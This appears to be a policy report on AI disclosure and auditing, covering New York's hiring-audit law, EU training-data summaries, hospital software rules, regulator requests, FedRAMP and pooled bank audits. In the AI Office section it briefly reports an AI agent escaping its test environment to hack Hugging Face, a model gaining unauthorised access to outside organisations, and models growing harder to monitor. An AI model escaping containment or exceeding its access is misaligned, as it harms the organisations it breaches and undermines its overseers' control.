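Disclosure may be worthwhile only for suppliers with enough customers, but how many they need depends on what they disclose. A fact sheet takes some hours to write, while an audit may cost tens of thousands of euros, so fact sheets are worthwhile for many more firms. This would explain why small vendors are enthusiastic about them. An unknown firm may also gain more from being noticed than a famous one does, and it then discloses whatever is easy to write. This fits the fact sheets, which describe the products'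 purpose much better than their performance.

In theory, good suppliers should also want buyers to compare them with bad ones. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of the G7 reports at a meeting of companies, officials and academics in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. They may have feared a low place, but they also had a fair argument, because the ranking would have compared unlike things. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 were about the whole company, one was mainly about specific models and ten mixed the two. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies with strong practices gain little from reports that nobody can compare, while those with gaps may not want comparison at all.

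The evidence on buyers fits the theory best. Withholding information hurts a supplier only if buyers notice, and in the survey by Smith and colleagues, 121 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether independent audits were available for the tool they used, and 112 couldn't say whether training-data information was. Professional buyers should be more alert, but the finance specialist who cared only about solving the problem is unlikely to rate a vendor lower for leaving out its test data.

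A bad test result is one explanation in the models for why suppliers hold back, but it is not among the vendors' reasons that Kuehnert and colleagues report. Interviews can show that cost and fear of rivals matter to some suppliers, but not how often suppliers cite these reasons to hide a poor product.

### Who answers, and what they do

Willingness to talk also varies with size. By June 2025, Ema and colleagues had interviewed people from 11 of the 14 large organisations they approached and none of the five smaller ones. They had sent the requests through contact forms, which a small firm may not check often. The five audiences the interviewees named (international bodies, governments, business partners, the public and their own staff) are those of large companies; a firm with 20 employees, for example, has little reason to write for the G7.

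Bogen and colleagues tried to reach people who hadn't reported. They advertised a survey on LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels and received 110 responses, most often from researchers. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The survey asked people who knew about the G7 reporting but hadn't taken part which questions might put organisations off, which is more useful than asking participants why they joined. It also asked, "Would you consider submitting to the HAIP reporting framework in the future?", though answering "yes" didn't commit respondents to anything.

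The study's ties to companies it covers are also a reason for some caution about its view that the reporting provides significant value. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all reported under the code, donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of the researchers has since taken a policy job at Amazon's cloud business. Brookings says that donations don't influence its findings, and the study doesn't simply promote large developers, since it criticises them for linking to their own documents instead of answering.

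Interviewees also have reasons to be guarded. Kuehnert and colleagues did their research in partnership with the leaders of the coalition, whose members are the vendors' customers. Most of the vendors they interviewed said they favoured more rigorous evaluation. That seems inconsistent with the number of fact sheets without results, although the interviewees may not have written those fact sheets. The Tokyo interviewees spoke anonymously and not as official representatives, which probably made them franker, but some shared a session with people from other companies.

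Suppliers that support disclosure in principle don't always disclose. Meta and Mistral were among the 17 organisations that helped develop the G7 questionnaire, but neither had submitted a report by late November 2025. According to Bogen and colleagues, most of those that did report failed to separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results.

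A customer can check some of the reasons vendors give for holding back. If a vendor blames its model supplier for the lack of training-data information, the customer can ask for the vendor's own test results instead. If the vendor is afraid of rivals, it can show the results under a confidentiality agreement, at least to a private customer. A vendor that still shares no results may not have tested its product.

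## What happened when disclosure became compulsory

Few laws requiring AI disclosure have applied long enough for anyone to study the results. The main cases are a New York City law on hiring software, the EU's rule on summaries of training data, an American rule on hospital software, and the first enforcement against the largest model developers. Researchers could count what companies published under the New York and EU rules, and they found large gaps. In the other two cases, much of the information goes to hospitals or regulators, so outsiders have less to judge.

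### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer in the city that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

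In the bias test described earlier, the recruitment company's product shortlisted 23% of the CVs with men's names and 18% of those with women's names, a ratio of 0.78. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. If an audit under New York's Local Law 144 found the same ratio, the bank would have to publish it, but the law would let the bank keep using the product.

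About five months after the law took effect, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Some of these employers weren't hiring in the city at the time. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives a fairer count, limited to 267 employers with open jobs under the city's jurisdiction, for which the researchers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. The share with an audit is about 5% in both counts. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer and may have missed some documents, though the researchers also asked employers in writing to correct errors.

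The right comparison would be with the number of employers that use a tool the law covers, but nobody knows that number. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two banks could therefore use the same CV-ranking product and only one would need an audit, and each bank decides for itself whether it needs one.

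Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply, might never have heard of the law, or might have had an audit done and kept the results private.

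Some employers had stopped using the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This legally reduces the number of audits. It isn't clear that applicants benefit, because the recruiters who replace the software may be biased too, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

The published audits look reassuring. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the documents from the student study were above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with bad results had good reasons to keep them private. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the person suing. In the simplest economic models, buyers assume the worst about a seller that discloses nothing.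 Job applicants can't do the same with employers, because most employers that publish no audit might not use a covered tool.

Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women, of whom four advanced, the true ratio would be 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could put many of the audited tools below 0.8.

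Researchers spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits, and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had audits among them. The city keeps no public register, and employers posted the reports in different parts of their websites. Some overwrote old audits with new ones, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy.

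The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants who don't know that software ranked their CVs have no reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When they tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

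According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Such checks could show how much weight recruiters really give to a score, which nobody can tell from a posted document.

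For some purposes, the law also puts the duty on the wrong company. New York can regulate employers in the city but not software firms based elsewhere, so the bank would have to publish the audit and the 20-person company would have no duty. But the bank and its auditor would not normally have access to the product's inner workings or training data.

### Summaries of training data in the EU

The EU's rule applies to the suppliers themselves, who must publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training data, using a template from the European Commission. They have until August 2027 to do this for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. The rule also covers open models, and its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

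The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped web content, user data and synthetic data. According to PYMNTS, developers must also list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, by amount of data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures for the size and composition of the data.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) broke the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given its name and a contact address. Each check scored 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partial information or 0 for insufficient information, and important checks carried more weight. One researcher scored each document and a second verified the scores. In the results, "transparency" means that the information is clear, complete,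 consistent and correct, and "usefulness" means that readers can find and understand it.

A search in January 2026 found only four labelled summaries and a similar file from Microsoft. It found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88% | 71% |
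| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's file had whole sections missing, and in response to one question about data the company said that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. But Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft didn't yet have to publish a summary for it, and may not have meant the file as one. Bria scored highly, but it says it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires little information, and the researchers didn't penalise developers for sections that didn't apply to them. The scores therefore show how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Outsiders also can't check a summary against the training data.

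Many more summaries appeared once the Commission could impose fines. In July 2026, Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* found no summaries from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI that used the template. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, and five days later AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, including some from all three companies. The duty and the template had been the same for a year, so the prospect of fines is the most likely reason for the increase, although developers had also released more models in the meantime.

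By early December the laboratory, where two of the quality assessment's three researchers work, had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but didn't have one. The next table is a count from *GPAI Training Transparency*, the public tracker where the AI Accountability Lab posts the grades.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
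|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, a small French developer | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |
| Writer | 0 | – | – | 2 |

All 13 summaries that scored B+ or higher for transparency came from smaller companies, open projects and public bodies. The largest developers evidently have enough staff to give clear answers, but fear of rivals and of copyright lawsuits might keep them from doing so.

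The last two rows are surprising because IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 Stanford index. They may have published many of the same facts elsewhere without producing the summary the law requires, or the laboratory may have missed their summaries. Either way, a copyright holder won't easily find the official document.

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the number of models without one more than doubled. Of the models on the laboratory's lists, 66% had a summary in August and 63% in December. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the later count includes summaries for some older models that didn't need one yet. Google also uses one document for a whole family of models, and a summary for one model can legally cover close variants. There is no official list of the models the rule covers, so researchers can't calculate a proper compliance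 rate.

The August summaries had serious gaps even where the template was specific. No developer named the websites it had crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but not which version, so publishers couldn't check whether their pages were included. Some wrote that they "may use" a method for filtering out illegal content. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

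The recruitment company would learn little from these summaries. For example, it might want to know whether its test CVs were in the model's training data, but it can't find out without knowing which websites the data came from and when it was collected.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Thousands of smaller developers share models through Hugging Face, and the law may have affected their documentation too. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the site's cards, which describe its models, datasets and applications, for references to the Act. They collected about 4.2 million cards in September 2026, just after the Commission gained its power to fine. Two people read every match and removed the false ones. Many of these came from the search term "AIA", which is also the language code for Arosi.

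The AI Act was mentioned in 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,129 included a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, often only a sentence or two long. Some developers wrote that they complied, and others wrote that users in the EU had to follow the law. Few explained how they had met any requirement. In nine cards, developers claimed that all or part of the Act didn't apply, and at least one mistook the guideline figure of 10²³ operations for a threshold in the Act itself.

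The figure of one in 3,000 does not measure compliance. Most models on the site are probably small, experimental or adapted from other models, so their developers may have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of open models are exempt from much of the documentation. A developer can also publish everything the law requires without naming the law. A fair study would identify the models the rules cover, then check each one for a training-data summary and a copyright policy.

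The statements are still informative. In the recruitment example, the 20-person company gets a warning from the instruction to comply with the AI Act, but no evidence for its legal file. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that the platform automatically check whether a model needs documentation and give developers a template. This could help with honest mistakes, although it would be hard to judge with software whether the contents were true.

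Other users rarely put pressure on developers. The researchers found 41 discussions on the site that mentioned the Act, and users reported an alleged violation in 15 of them. One person started ten of those 15, and other users reported that person for spam in three of them.

### Predictive tools in American hospitals

The US government used its certification programme for electronic health records to make suppliers disclose facts about predictive software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all American hospitals use certified systems, partly because of Medicare's payment rules. In December 2023 the health department issued a rule, HTI-1, that lists 31 facts to disclose about predictive tools, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Since January 2025, suppliers of certified systems have had to give users these facts about the tools they supply.

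The list includes the tool's purpose, the data used to train it, and results for accuracy and fairness. It covers more than the EU's minimum list for companies that build on general-purpose models. For some items, such as tests on data from outside the original source, the supplier may state that it has no information. That answer is still useful to a hospital, because it shows that the supplier has no such test to offer.

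Hospital staff can read the facts inside the software. The public gets only a summary of how the supplier manages risks, so outside researchers can't score the entries as they scored the EU summaries. The rule also does little about small specialised suppliers that sell directly to hospitals. If a hospital adds another company's tool to its record system, the system's supplier only has to provide a place to record the facts, and the rule doesn't require the tool's maker to supply them.

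A fair test is whether hospitals now choose or check their tools differently. One baseline is a 2023 national survey, in which Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. If the rule works, a later survey should show more hospitals testing tools or rejecting weak ones.

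The rule had little time to have such effects. In December 2025, less than a year after suppliers had to comply, the health department proposed removing the list as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. The proposal did not repeal the rule, but suppliers that expected repeal had little reason to spend money on better entries.

### The AI Office's questions

Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has also been able to demand documents from model developers, test their models and require changes. The first formal requests date from 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give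 outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the companies included developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions. A company that ignores such a request receives a second, and faces a fine if it ignores that too.

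Virkkunen said some developers of advanced models didn't get the security questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Receiving a request therefore doesn't mean that a company is less open than its competitors. Comparing the companies would require knowing what each had already supplied, which the Commission hasn't published.

Voluntary disclosure fell short in at least two cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report, says the Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered about two summer incidents were insufficient. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These two companies had the highest overall scores in the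 Future of Life Institute's safety index, so even a relatively open developer may not publish what a regulator needs after an incident. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

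The answers go to the Commission, so the recruitment company won't see them unless a developer also changes its public or customer documents. The Office must also check whether the answers are true. Uuk describes an open letter from three campaign groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament, which argues that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations and calls for the EU to verify claims about computing and test results. One of those groups, Pour Demain, also recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

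More staff wouldn't solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, points out that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices, and each developer would have to state its position on them. Developers would still make the choices, but the choices would be easier to compare.

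### A complaints channel for downstream providers

The 20-person company can now complain to the European Commission if a model developer refuses to give it the documents that Article 53 requires. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report suspected breaches by its developer. The company has to explain why it qualifies, give reasons for its complaint and describe the alleged breach in enough detail for the Commission to assess it. The Commission promises to examine the information in confidence, but doesn't give a deadline.

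The company can't complain anonymously. The AI Office keeps the file for ten years after closing the case, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Even if the Office never names the company, a developer that has recently refused one customer's request may guess who complained. A small firm that depends on that developer's model might decide not to risk complaining. A low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that developers are meeting their duties, as it was in New York.

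The company also can't use this channel to get information that the developer doesn't owe it. If the developer has supplied every item on the EU's minimum list but no bias results, the company would have to argue that it still lacks the "good understanding" of the model required by Article 53. A Commission decision on such a complaint would help many other companies by clarifying how much information that phrase requires.

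### California's first publications

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, shortly after Anthropic published a safety framework written for the law. SB 53 probably contributed to the longer frameworks that the Future of Life Institute found by July, but the EU's rules were taking effect in the same period. To separate their effects, a study would have to compare each company's documents before and after each deadline, and preferably include developers covered by only one of the laws.

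An early dispute showed how hard the law may be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI, which had written the rule, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so an accusation like this has no legal effect unless that office takes it up.

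The law also requires incident reports and internal-risk summaries, but these go only to California's emergency services office. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised yearly reports on the incidents. These may show how common such incidents are, but customers won't be able to tell which supplier had them.

### What made the rules work or fail

The table compares how the rules are designed.

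| Rule | Content | Who receives it | Public register | Penalty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audits | Fixed statistics by sex and race | Job applicants and the public | None | Up to $1,500 a day | The city, mostly after complaints |
| EU training-data summaries | Template with some broad answers | The public, especially copyright holders | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, since August 2026 | The AI Office |
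| American hospital software | 31 set facts | Hospital staff using the tool | None for the facts | Possible loss of certification | Certification bodies |
| AI Office requests | Questions chosen for each case | The European Commission | None | Fines for companies that keep refusing | The AI Office |
| California's frameworks | Set topics, but developers write their own limits | The public | None | Up to $1 million per violation | The Attorney General |

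Fixing the content of a disclosure helps mainly because it makes gaps visible. Researchers could see that developers hadn't named the websites they crawled because the template required those names. In California, a reader can see that a framework is vague but can't easily show that anything is missing. New York also fixed the content, but few audits followed because employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them. A rule therefore also needs a test of coverage that outsiders can apply. They can usually tell whether a model has been released, but not how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

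Disclosure to a named recipient helps when that recipient has a decision to make. A hospital can refuse to use a tool that has no results for its kind of patients, but a job applicant who reads an audit can do little except decide not to apply. Of the four groups of recipients in the table, hospitals and the Commission are also best placed to ask follow-up questions.

A public register would have saved the New York researchers most of the hundreds of hours they spent, and it would have preserved the audits that employers overwrote. It could also have recorded which employers used a tool but considered themselves exempt, and why, so that the city could check doubtful cases. But a register doesn't improve the documents in it, as the thin summaries of American medical devices show.

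The EU provides the best evidence on penalties, because the duty stayed the same while the risk of a fine changed. Large developers published summaries around the date when fines became possible, but most earned a C or a D. The threat of a fine may be enough to make a company publish something, but the quality depends on whether anyone will reject a poor summary. New York's fines were too unlikely to matter much. If an employer had a 1% chance of being fined the maximum of $547,500, its expected fine would be $5,475, which could easily be less than the cost of an audit.

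Checking disclosures also takes skill. The city's staff and the state's auditors read documents from the same 32 companies and reached very different results, even though the law specified which figures to report. Judging whether a developer has tested a model properly is much harder, and a regulator that can't do it may accept a complete form as proof of a safe product.

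## Shared audits and reusable certificates

Few customers or regulators have the skill and money to check every supplier's evidence, so some of them share the work. In a pooled audit, several customers send a joint team to inspect a supplier they all use. With a reusable certificate, the supplier pays for one assessment and shows the result to every customer. In a layered audit, one auditor examines a base model, and the auditors of products built on it examine only what each product adds. European banks have pooled their audits of cloud companies since 2017, and reusable certificates are common in computer security, but layered audits of AI are still mostly an idea.

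### Pooled audits by European banks

Banks that outsource important work normally need the right to inspect the supplier. Dozens of banks that use the same cloud company would each inspect the same data centres if they did not share audits. RPC's *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits* (2017) reports that in May 2017 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, issued guidance that let banks take part in pooled audits.

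A group of financial companies began working on one the next month. Girg and Bahnemann (2018), in *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*, describe the method from inside Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator. The group tried it on Amazon's cloud in late 2017 and then began a full audit of Microsoft's. An audit runs as follows:

1. Each bank makes sure that its own contract with the cloud company gives it the right to audit.
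2. The cloud company relaxes its confidentiality agreements so that the banks can share information with one another.
3. The banks agree on the scope. Each provides at least one auditor and a legal contact, and pays its own costs.
4. The joint team requests documents, inspects data centres and writes down what it finds.
5. The cloud company checks these findings for factual errors.
6. Each bank gets all the evidence and decides what it means for its own risks.

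The customers' own auditors do the work, so the supplier neither chooses nor pays them.

Girg and Bahnemann illustrate the saving with round numbers. Suppose an audit takes the cloud company 100 units of effort, 80 on questions every bank asks and 20 on questions specific to one bank. Two separate audits take 200 units, while a joint one takes 120. For n banks, the joint audit takes 80 + 20n units instead of 100n. According to Urbas (2021), who worked for Google Cloud, the group had 39 banks and insurers. If all of them joined one audit, the effort would fall from 3,900 units to 860, or by 78%. However, only some members take part in any one audit, and nobody has published measured savings.

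Pooled audits are slow, however. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that its 2024 audit by the group ran from February to December, with all the fieldwork on site at two locations. The audit covered areas including data protection, incident response, access by privileged staff and change management. AWS's announcement doesn't include the findings. A similar group for banks in London dates from 2019, but *The WCIT and Grant Thornton collaborate on first global audit*, a press release published by Kalkine Media, announced the group's first completed audit only in January 2025.

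The European group also checks only the data centres, machines and staff that the cloud company manages, not how a bank sets its own passwords, permissions and monitoring. Customers make serious mistakes with these settings. An audit for the FDIC OIG, the inspector general of the agency that insures American bank deposits, found that the agency didn't consistently limit staff to the access they needed and didn't adequately monitor activity on its cloud systems. Even a perfect audit of the cloud company would have missed both problems. In the recruitment example, a pooled audit of the 20-person company wouldn't show whether a bank's recruiters reject everyone below a certain score without reading the CVs.

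The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets out how far banks can rely on other people's checks of computing services that support their critical or important functions. A bank can use its own audits, pooled audits, certificates, or audit reports that the supplier provides, but it may not rely solely on certificates and supplier-provided reports over time. Before using either, it must check that they cover the systems it cares about, include tests of whether the controls work in practice, and are not obsolete. It must also have the right to ask for a wider scope and to carry out its own audits.

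These rules probably don't cover CV-ranking software at most banks, because recruitment is rarely a critical function. But ten banks that use the same product could write audit rights into their contracts and send one team, so that a supplier with 20 employees would host one audit instead of ten. Pooling would be harder one step up the supply chain. Cloud companies accept bank auditors because banks can't otherwise put critical work on their systems, but a recruitment company that rents a model on standard terms has no audit rights to pool.

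Small customers may also struggle to organise a joint audit. According to one submission in the EBA's *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, small and medium-sized institutions in some countries jointly appoint an outside auditor, which reduces the cost to each. According to another submission, customers typically find pooled audits hard to arrange, and suppliers should arrange them instead. That would save customers work but give suppliers influence over their own audits.

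### One federal authorisation for many agencies

The largest test of reusable certificates is FedRAMP, the programme the US government has used since 2011 to check the security of cloud services. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, quotes the programme's motto as "do once, use many times". An assessment firm examines a service, an agency or a joint board authorises it, and other agencies can then reuse the file.

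Agencies do reuse the authorisations. The U.S. Congress recorded that by the end of the 2021 fiscal year, 239 cloud providers had authorisations, which agencies had reused more than 2,700 times, or about 11 times each on average. GAO found that the number of authorisations at the 24 largest agencies rose by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023, but nine agencies were still using some services without the required authorisation. More recent figures are harder to find because FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse data in July 2026.

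GAO asked six agencies and 13 suppliers, three of them small businesses, what an authorisation cost. Their estimates ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because they counted different things. Even the lowest estimate would be a large expense for a firm with revenue of €3 million. Suppliers also had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them. This is especially hard for newcomers, which need an interested customer before they can get the authorisation that would attract customers. According to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), officials estimated that a new, more automated process had cut the time for an authorisation to about five weeks, from an average of over a year in 2024.

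The supplier hires and pays the assessment firm. ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, found that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, despite years of concern about its security. In an article on the lessons for government use of AI, ProPublica reports that two assessment firms had recommended the product. The government's reviewers were less convinced because they lacked detailed security documents. *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the finding that the authorisation came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies but still helped Microsoft expand its government business. A former Microsoft employee who worked on several of these assessments told ProPublica that the company's role resembled "leading the witness".

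This is one product out of hundreds, and an investigation naturally picks a bad case. But it shows how a reusable certificate can fail if an agency sees the word "authorised" and never reads the warning attached to it.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Private customers more often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the reliability of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Suppliers normally show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

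The auditor can leave out the controls of the supplier's own suppliers, which is called the carve-out method. If the recruitment company's report carves out the model developer, the bank learns very little about the developer and has to obtain the developer's own report.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. A certification body checks whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, with policies, named people in charge, assessments of risks and impacts, and a way to correct mistakes. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum level of fairness. The recruitment company could find that its product shortlists men five percentage points more often than women with identical CVs, record the finding, have a manager accept the risk, and still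 be certified. The certificate also doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, for which the European standards bodies wrote a separate standard on quality management.

| Scheme | What it covers | Cost to a small supplier | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled bank audit | The supplier's controls, within the scope the banks choose | Staff time; no published figures | How each customer uses the service |
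| FedRAMP authorisation | Whether a cloud service meets federal security requirements | Estimates from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, for suppliers and agencies of all sizes | Whether an AI product is accurate or fair |
| SOC 2 report | Controls for security and any other subjects the supplier adds | Private quotations, commonly in the tens of thousands of dollars | The quality of the AI's decisions, and often the supplier's own suppliers |
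| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's system for managing AI | Private quotations that depend on its size and scope | How well any particular product performs |

Most published prices for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 come from firms that sell these services, and the prices often exclude the staff time needed to prepare. A 20-person company may spend more on writing procedures and collecting records than on the auditor.

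None of these documents would answer the bank's question about bias, so it also needs test results for the product.

### Auditing a base model once

A layered audit could include those results and still avoid repeated work. An auditor would first examine the language model that the recruitment company rents. The auditor could check how the developer selected and filtered the training data, how the developer protects the model from theft, what its safety tests found and how it announces updates. The auditor could also run standard bias tests. The report would name the exact version and settings, and every company that builds on the model could use it. In the earlier break-even example, sharing this part of the audit among 30 suppliers reduced each supplier's bill from €60,000 to €16,500.

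A second auditor would then examine the recruitment product. The table divides the questions between them.

| Question | Audit of the base model | Audit of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer look for skewed training data and try to correct it? | Yes | No need to repeat |
| Does the model favour some groups in standard tests? | Yes | Uses the result as background |
| Does the CV-reading step drop dates from unusual layouts? | No | Yes, by testing that step alone |
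| Does the model treat missing dates as years out of work? | Only if the auditor thinks of trying it | Yes, by testing the step and the model together |
| Do CVs in Italian get lower scores under the company's prompt? | No | Yes, by testing the finished product |
| How large is the gap between men and women on the shortlist? | No | Yes, at the cut-offs that clients use |
| Do recruiters correct bad scores? | No | Only with evidence from the bank |

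A good result for the model may not carry over to the product, as the shortlist question shows. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher than women's, a small difference compared with the spread within each group. If a bank shortlists half of the applicants, it takes about 54% of the men and 46% of the women. The women's rate is 0.85 times the men's, which passes the American four-fifths rule. If another bank uses the same model and prompt, and gets the same scores, but shortlists only one applicant in 20, it takes about 6.1% of the men and 4.0% of the women. That ratio is 0.66, which fails.

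So the second auditor has to test the whole system, not only the parts that the recruitment company added, by putting in CVs and counting who appears on the shortlist. It can skip inspecting the developer's training data, security and staff, which would be expensive and which a small company couldn't arrange.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by examining one part. They warn about model audits that ignore the company that develops the model, but a product auditor who relies too much on the base-model report would make the same mistake. Tests of a model in English with its safety filters on provide little evidence about a product that reads Italian CVs with different settings. The product auditor therefore needs to read the conditions of the base-model audit as well as its conclusion.

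### The Gujarat trial

In most of these schemes the supplier chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether that matters is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories with high pollution potential already had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year. The regulator could withdraw an auditor's licence for false reports. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than honest measurements would have cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

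The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities. A random draw left 240 under the old system and put 233 under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
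- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

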